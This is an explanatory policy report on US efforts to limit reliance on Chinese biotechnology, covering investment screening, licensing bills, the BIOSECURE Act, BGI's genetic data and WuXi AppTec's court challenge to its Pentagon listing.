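In 2024, Rozo proposed biomanufacturing as a way to address the supply of active ingredients. Producers now extract these ingredients from nature or make them by chemical synthesis. Synthesis is cheap, but it uses a lot of energy and leaves toxic waste, which is one reason the United States let it move abroad. Engineers could instead alter the metabolism of living cells so that the cells produce the ingredients. In her account, these "cell factories" would be cleaner, and Americans might accept them nearby.

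The obstacle is that cell factories would have to compete on price with chemical plants, which Rozo conceded can make ingredients "at a really low cost". Other industrial biotechnology faces the same entrenched competition. Production at scale is also difficult, and Rozo called making even human insulin in quantity a "massive undertaking". According to Doshi, Chinese competitors have used subsidies and very low prices to secure their position. They could cut prices again once a new American plant opened.

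Amoxicillin is an awkward example of the case for biomanufacturing, because its production already begins with the mould that makes penicillin and still moved to China. Biomanufacturing might remove the pollution that helped drive factories abroad, but production would still cost less in China. Either the government would have to pay more for a secure supply, through subsidies and guaranteed purchases, or patients and insurers would, through higher prices.

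### Restricting the deals

Since January 2025, a US Treasury programme has screened some American investment in China. It requires investors to report certain deals in semiconductors and AI and bans others. The programme had received about 100 reports when the Treasury proposed expanding it in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Congress had given the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act lists five sectors, none of them biotechnology, but lets the Treasury secretary add more. Secretary Scott Bessent proposed adding biotechnology on 22 October 2026.

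The rule would cover most kinds of medicine, from small molecules to vaccines and gene therapies. China Economic Review's *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech* (2026) says the rule could affect joint ventures, share purchases and the offshore companies that Chinese drugmakers set up to develop their drugs abroad. It would not cover ordinary licensing, according to the full headline of Liu's *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (2026). Companies would therefore have a reason to buy a drug's rights outright instead of investing in its inventor.

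The commission called the proposal "a prudent step". It fits the commission's 2025 recommendation to limit American investment in some Chinese biotechnology, but it would not affect most of the activity that the November report warns about. Royalties and know-how could still flow to China.

The Biotech Investment National Security Act would close that gap. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and the Democrat Debbie Dingell proposed a House version on 2 June 2026. A Senate version followed on 6 August, two days after Rozo testified. Bergeson (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent "Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China"*, explains that the bill would subject licensing deals with covered Chinese companies to Treasury review, along with joint ventures and share purchases. The Treasury would have a year to write the rules, and the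 Pentagon would have 60 days to assess whether American money going into Chinese biotechnology harms national security. Rozo did not mention the bill in her testimony, although the House version already existed. The commission's endorsement in November covered only the narrower Treasury rule.

Moolenaar's committee went further on 23 November with 12 recommendations, mostly about clinical trials. It wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, to restrict its use of Chinese trial data and to reject data from military hospitals and from Xinjiang. The committee says Chinese officials impeded FDA inspections at such sites, where Bristol Myers Squibb and Merck had run trials. It also wants to press the international body that harmonises drug-testing standards to suspend China. These measures would affect licensing indirectly, because a Chinese molecule is worth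 less to an American buyer who must repeat its trials.

The House Select Committee on China's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee's Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) quotes Kelly, the commission's former chair, among other supporters. He gave his endorsement as head of Ginkgo, two years after leaving the commission, and not on its behalf. Rozo does not appear to have taken a public position on the committee's report.

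### Objections from investors and companies

Investors, executives and analysts at the June 2026 annual meeting of BIO, the main biotechnology lobby, worried that blanket bans would discourage American entrepreneurs. Start-ups can build on licensed Chinese molecules too, so a ban would remove one way to found a company. C4IP (2026), a group that campaigns for strong patents, supported the Treasury's security aims but warned of unintended harm to American biotechnology.

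The commission replies that the deals send China American capital that would otherwise fund research at home, and Doshi argues that the United States is financing its own displacement. Some investors agree. Joe Lonsdale, founder of the venture firm 8VC, backed the Select Committee and said that Chinese companies licensing drugs into the United States should be treated as American companies are in China. The disagreement is partly about who gains. A large drugmaker benefits from cheap Chinese drug candidates, but an American laboratory that hoped to sell it a candidate loses a customer.

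Another criticism is that Washington is protecting its commercial lead and calling it security. Li's article in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes Edita Hamzic, an analyst at the British firm GlobalData, who said the American response reflects concerns about "competitiveness and technological leadership". Rozo is unlikely to deny this, because she sees commercial leadership and security as inseparable. She told the Senate that the country leading in biotechnology would gain lasting economic, geopolitical and security advantages. But if commercial leadership is a matter of security, almost any successful Chinese drug counts as a threat, whether or not China would withhold it.

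If the US restricted licensing, a Chinese company could still invent a cancer drug and sell the rights in Europe. Americans would then have to import the drug or do without it, which is close to the situation Rozo wants to avoid. A review that allowed licences with full manufacturing rights and blocked those that left production in China would address her concern about control more directly than a ban.

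BIO prefers to speed up drug development in the US, according to *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'* (Wu, 2026), which covered its seven-part proposal in November. Rozo wants this too. The only bill she praised by name in August was the American Innovation and Jobs Act, which would let companies deduct their full research costs immediately and would not restrict deals with China.

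## BGI, WuXi AppTec and the BIOSECURE Act

In late 2026 the limits on licensing were still proposals, but Congress had already acted against Chinese companies that supply American laboratories and drug makers. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, bars federal money from going to certain foreign biotechnology companies, directly or through contractors. The debate has centred on BGI, which sequences DNA, and WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies. Rozo has made a detailed case against BGI but has said very little about WuXi AppTec.

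### Rozo's case against BGI

In her February 2024 statement, Rozo called DNA sequencing (reading the order of the letters in a DNA sample) a possible "chokepoint" because so much of biotechnology depends on it. BGI began as a state-backed laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and split off in 1999 to join the Human Genome Project. In 2010 the China Development Bank lent it $1.5 billion over ten years. BGI bought 128 high-end sequencers from the American company Illumina, which gave it the largest sequencing capacity in the world.

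In 2013 BGI bought Complete Genomics, an American company with its own sequencing technology, and could then make machines to compete with Illumina's. Illumina had made a rival bid, but the Federal Trade Commission worried that Illumina was becoming too dominant. The US government committee that reviews foreign takeovers cleared the sale to BGI despite some national security concerns.

BGI continued to receive state support, including more than $30 million from Chinese state funds in 2021. It built and runs the China National GeneBank, the government's genetic database, which holds tens of millions of samples from people, plants, animals and microbes. In 2020 BGI said it could sequence a human genome for $100. Rozo put the general cost in 2024 at just under $600. She attributed BGI's low prices largely to subsidies but did not calculate how much of the difference they explain.

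She also cited BGI's collection of genetic data from minorities in Xinjiang and Tibet, and a 2021 Reuters count of at least twelve studies that BGI had published with the Chinese military since 2010. Rozo did not say what the studies were about, and joint papers prove contact with the army without proving that the research had a military purpose. The Pentagon put BGI on its list of "Chinese military companies" in 2022. The Commerce Department restricted exports to BGI, citing "a significant risk of diversion to China's military programs".

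In a statement that Rozo quoted, BGI replied that "none of BGI Group is state-owned or state controlled" and that all its work is civilian. The company also says that it does not serve patients in the United States and has no access to Americans' genetic data, according to ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026), an Associated Press story. Private ownership does not answer much of Rozo's case, because a private company can still take state loans and run a state gene bank. But the claim about data contradicts her account of BGI's sequencing work for American healthcare providers and researchers. She did not say how many Americans' data BGI holds.

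### Machines and services

Rozo distinguished between selling sequencing machines and selling sequencing as a service. A hospital that buys a sequencer can run its own samples and keep the results in-house. If it sends the samples to a sequencing service, the provider produces the data and may be able to keep a copy. Illumina, with about 80 percent of the world market by her figures, mainly sells machines. BGI sells machines too, but it also sequences samples for customers at centres in mainland China, Hong Kong and Europe. Rozo said the major American companies offered no such service.

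By this reasoning, most of the risk to data comes from services, but Rozo also worried about machines. Chinese institutions sold or donated BGI equipment to 80 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, which she said gave China a means of collecting genetic data. She did not explain how the data would get from a customer's machine to China. Software or maintenance might provide a route, but she also said the customer can keep the data.

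The Justice Department's rule under Executive Order 14117, the 2024 order on bulk data, deals with services more directly than the BIOSECURE Act. According to Mayer Brown's *Biotechnology and National Security* (2026), the rule took effect in April 2025, has a threshold as low as 100 Americans for genetic and similar data, and applies even if names are removed. It also applies regardless of who is paying, whereas the Act applies only to federal money.

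### From the 2024 bill to the 2025 law

Members of the House introduced the BIOSECURE Act in January 2024. According to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026), the 2024 legislation named BGI, its affiliate MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics.

On 31 January, the day before Rozo testified, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) wrote to the leaders of two congressional committees in support of a ban on federal purchases from "concerning Chinese biotechnology companies". Rozo's name is the first of eight in the signature block, which does not include Kelly, then the chair.

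The letter compared BGI with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Congress had acted against Huawei only after its equipment was well established in American networks, and removing it was expensive. The commissioners wanted to act earlier against BGI. They warned that China would help BGI drive its competitors out of the market, and that Chinese data security laws require companies to share data with the government. They also cited BGI's prenatal test, which more than eight million women in 52 countries had taken, and reports that a government-funded database stored the data.

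A second letter followed in May. The commission's announcement (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, 2024) attributes it to "several Commissioners" and quotes only one of them, Alexander Titus. It does not name the signatories, so it does not show whether Rozo was one of them.

The House passed the bill in September 2024 by 306 votes to 81, but the Senate did not take it up. Congress also left it out of the 2025 defence authorisation act (Covington, *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA*, 2025), but included a revised version in the 2026 act as section 851. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the House approved that act by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. Those votes were on the whole act, so they are weak evidence of support for the biotechnology section.

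The final text names no companies. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025) finds the basic prohibition unchanged, and Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025) describes several other changes as favourable to industry.

### What the Act bans

The White House Office of Management and Budget decides which firms are "biotechnology companies of concern". It can name a company from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies if that company has any involvement in biotechnology equipment or services. The commission had recommended using the Pentagon's list in this way.

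The budget office can also list a company that the Pentagon has not. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, the office must then find that the company is controlled by, or acts for, a foreign adversary's government and poses a risk to national security. Under the U.S. Senate's *BIOSECURE Act of 2025* (2025), a separate bill with a very similar structure, a company would pose a risk if it did joint research with a foreign military, gave a foreign government data about people's genes or proteins, or obtained such data without consent.

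Federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a listed company, or sign or renew a contract with anyone who would use such equipment or services to carry it out. Recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend that money on them either. The categories of equipment and services are broad and include laboratory instruments, the software that runs them, data storage, disease detection and genealogy services, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

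The exceptions cover intelligence work, health care for government staff overseas, publicly available human data, and supplies for a declared public health emergency. An agency can also waive the ban if the budget office approves and Congress is told. Another exception concerns Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, which normally covers a company's drugs only if the company offers them to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the Senate bill's wording, Medicaid still covers the drugs if the ban is the only reason the company cannot do so. Greenberg Traurig describes similar relief for Medicare Part B, which pays for drugs that doctors administer to older patients. Much public spending on medicines therefore falls outside the ban.

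The ban will take effect slowly. The budget office must publish its first list by 18 December 2026 and issue guidance within another 180 days. Regulators then have a year to rewrite the federal purchasing rules. If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban will begin in August or September 2028. Contracts signed before then can continue until about June 2033, unless the supplier was already on the Pentagon's list when the Act became law. BGI and MGI were already on that list, so they get no grace period.

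Suppose an American company sells an antiviral to the health department for an emergency stockpile, and a cancer drug to private hospitals. A Chinese contractor on the budget office's list makes the ingredients for both. Once the ban begins, the department may not sign a new contract for the antiviral if the company will use the contractor to fulfil it. The company may still use the contractor for the cancer drug, because that work is not part of a federal contract. If the company had signed its supply agreement for the antiviral before the ban began, and the Pentagon added the contractor to its own list only in 2026, the company could keep using the contractor for the antiviral until about 2033.

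A company selling to the Pentagon would have less time. From 30 June 2027, a separate law bars the Pentagon from buying goods that contain anything supplied, at any level of the supply chain, by a company on the Pentagon's own list.

### WuXi AppTec and the Pentagon's evidence

WuXi AppTec sells research, testing and manufacturing to drug companies and has no medicines of its own. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the company has more than 4,000 customers, over 1,000 of them American, and American customers provided about 70 percent of its revenue in 2025. It has six sites in the United States and has spent about $600 million on a factory in Delaware.

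Rozo mentions the WuXi group once in her 2024 statement, saying that WuXi PharmaTech bought the American genome-analysis firm NextCODE Health in 2015, which increased its access to American doctors and patients. The commission's January letter also mentions "WuXi" once, as a supplier that American researchers need and, by implication, a company of concern. Neither document says that WuXi works with the Chinese military.

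On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list with a one-sentence justification. WuXi sued three days later, and the Pentagon had to produce the internal report behind the decision.

The report's leading claim was that a state-owned aviation company held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund. The fund had actually put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that the holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company.

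The Pentagon also claimed that WuXi had run studies with five universities under the supervision of China's defence science agency, and another with a military hospital. It relied on a Chinese government record of approvals for research on human genetic material, but the record listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The applicants were other organisations, mostly international drug companies. The Danish company Novo Nordisk had applied for the study at the military hospital, and the University of Michigan had applied for one at a hospital affiliated with one of the five universities. The judge remarked that, by the Pentagon's logic, Michigan would be a Chinese military company too.

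On 7 August the judge ordered the Pentagon not to enforce the listing while the case continued. He found that the Pentagon had probably acted unlawfully because it had misread its evidence. He did not find that WuXi had no military ties, but this was still a serious failure for the Pentagon, because courts defer heavily to the government on national security. WuXi has denied the allegations throughout. Fierce Pharma's *WuXi AppTec scores temporary win* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "we do not provide services to the PRC military".

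In November the Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from its list of Chinese military companies. Yicai Global reported the company's announcement in *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). The removal was "without prejudice to relisting", according to the official notice quoted in Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*.

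### The lists in December 2026

In early December, the budget office appeared not to have published its first list. BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics and Novogene are obvious candidates because all four are on the Pentagon's list, which added Novogene in June. WuXi AppTec is a less certain candidate. The court called a Pentagon listing "necessary" for a company to fall under the Act, but that is true of only one of the two ways a company can be covered. Greenberg Traurig points out that the budget office was not a party to the case and could still list WuXi on its own findings. The office would need better evidence than the Pentagon had.

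BGI already faces a broader restriction. On 28 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. It alleged that the companies either used materials from Xinjiang or worked with the regional government to recruit or move forced labourers. It also said they had supported genetic testing there that helped China monitor and repress minorities. BGI denied using forced labour in any form. The state newspaper China Daily responded the next day with *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026).

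The import ban took effect immediately and applies to private buyers as well as federal ones. But it covers goods, so it mainly affects BGI's machines and supplies. It does not directly address sequencing services abroad, which pose the greater risk to data under Rozo's distinction.

### What Rozo wanted beyond a ban

Rozo warned in 2024 that the United States could not rely only on broad export controls, because Chinese companies have complex networks of subsidiaries and can quickly move business between them to avoid sanctions. BGI alone had more than a hundred subsidiaries. She was talking about exports, but the same problem affects any list of companies. Under the Senate bill, the ban covers a subsidiary only if the budget office finds that the subsidiary itself meets the criteria. The office must review its list at least once a year, but a company can reorganise in less time than that.

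The commissioners also wanted Congress to support American companies that could replace the Chinese suppliers. In their January letter, they admitted that a ban alone could make research "harder or more expensive", and in their May letter they asked for resilient supply chains. The Senate bill authorised no additional funds. Other sections of the 2026 defence act support factories that use living cells to make products, mainly for defence. This support might eventually help some manufacturers, but it would not replace a cheap sequencing service or a contract laboratory.

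### Objections to the Act

Drug makers object to the cost and the delay. Greenberg Traurig estimates that moving production of a biological drug to another manufacturer takes 12 to 24 months. The Food and Drug Administration must also approve the new site, and a change made while it is reviewing a drug can extend the review. If many companies switch at once, they will compete for the same few factories. The commissioners responded by citing Huawei as evidence that the longer Washington waits, the more it will cost to stop relying on Chinese suppliers.

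The Act's long transition was meant to soften this, but WuXi's customers did not wait. Within weeks of the June listing, several paused projects or moved them elsewhere, two of them expressly to protect their government funding. One supplier stopped shipments. The judge thought these decisions were logical because a customer who expects to leave eventually has good reason to start early. WuXi lost business because of an error in a Pentagon report, and the court thought the company was unlikely to recover it.

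This also strengthens the complaint that the public evidence is thin. The government can reply that it holds classified information and that a court reviewing one report does not see everything. But the Pentagon defended its three public grounds as sufficient, and all three failed. The complaint is weaker in BGI's case, because the evidence about the loan, the gene bank and the joint studies does not depend on a misread table.

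Critics also suspect that Washington is protecting American companies from competition. The commissioners openly stated that aim in their letter, writing that the ban should discourage others from working with Chinese companies that "unfairly compete" with American ones, among others. If state support lets BGI sell below cost, that is a fair complaint about trade, but a ban would also remove a competitor to Illumina, whose dominance worried American regulators in 2012. Laboratories could pay more for sequencing as a result, whether or not BGI ever misused their data.

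Scientists may lose partners as well as suppliers. The Act restricts equipment and services, not joint research, but other agencies have begun to use the same lists. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced that it would bar the use of its funds for collaborations with organisations on several of these lists, including the Pentagon's. It argued that safeguards for such projects were "not sufficient". A mistaken listing could therefore also end a research project.
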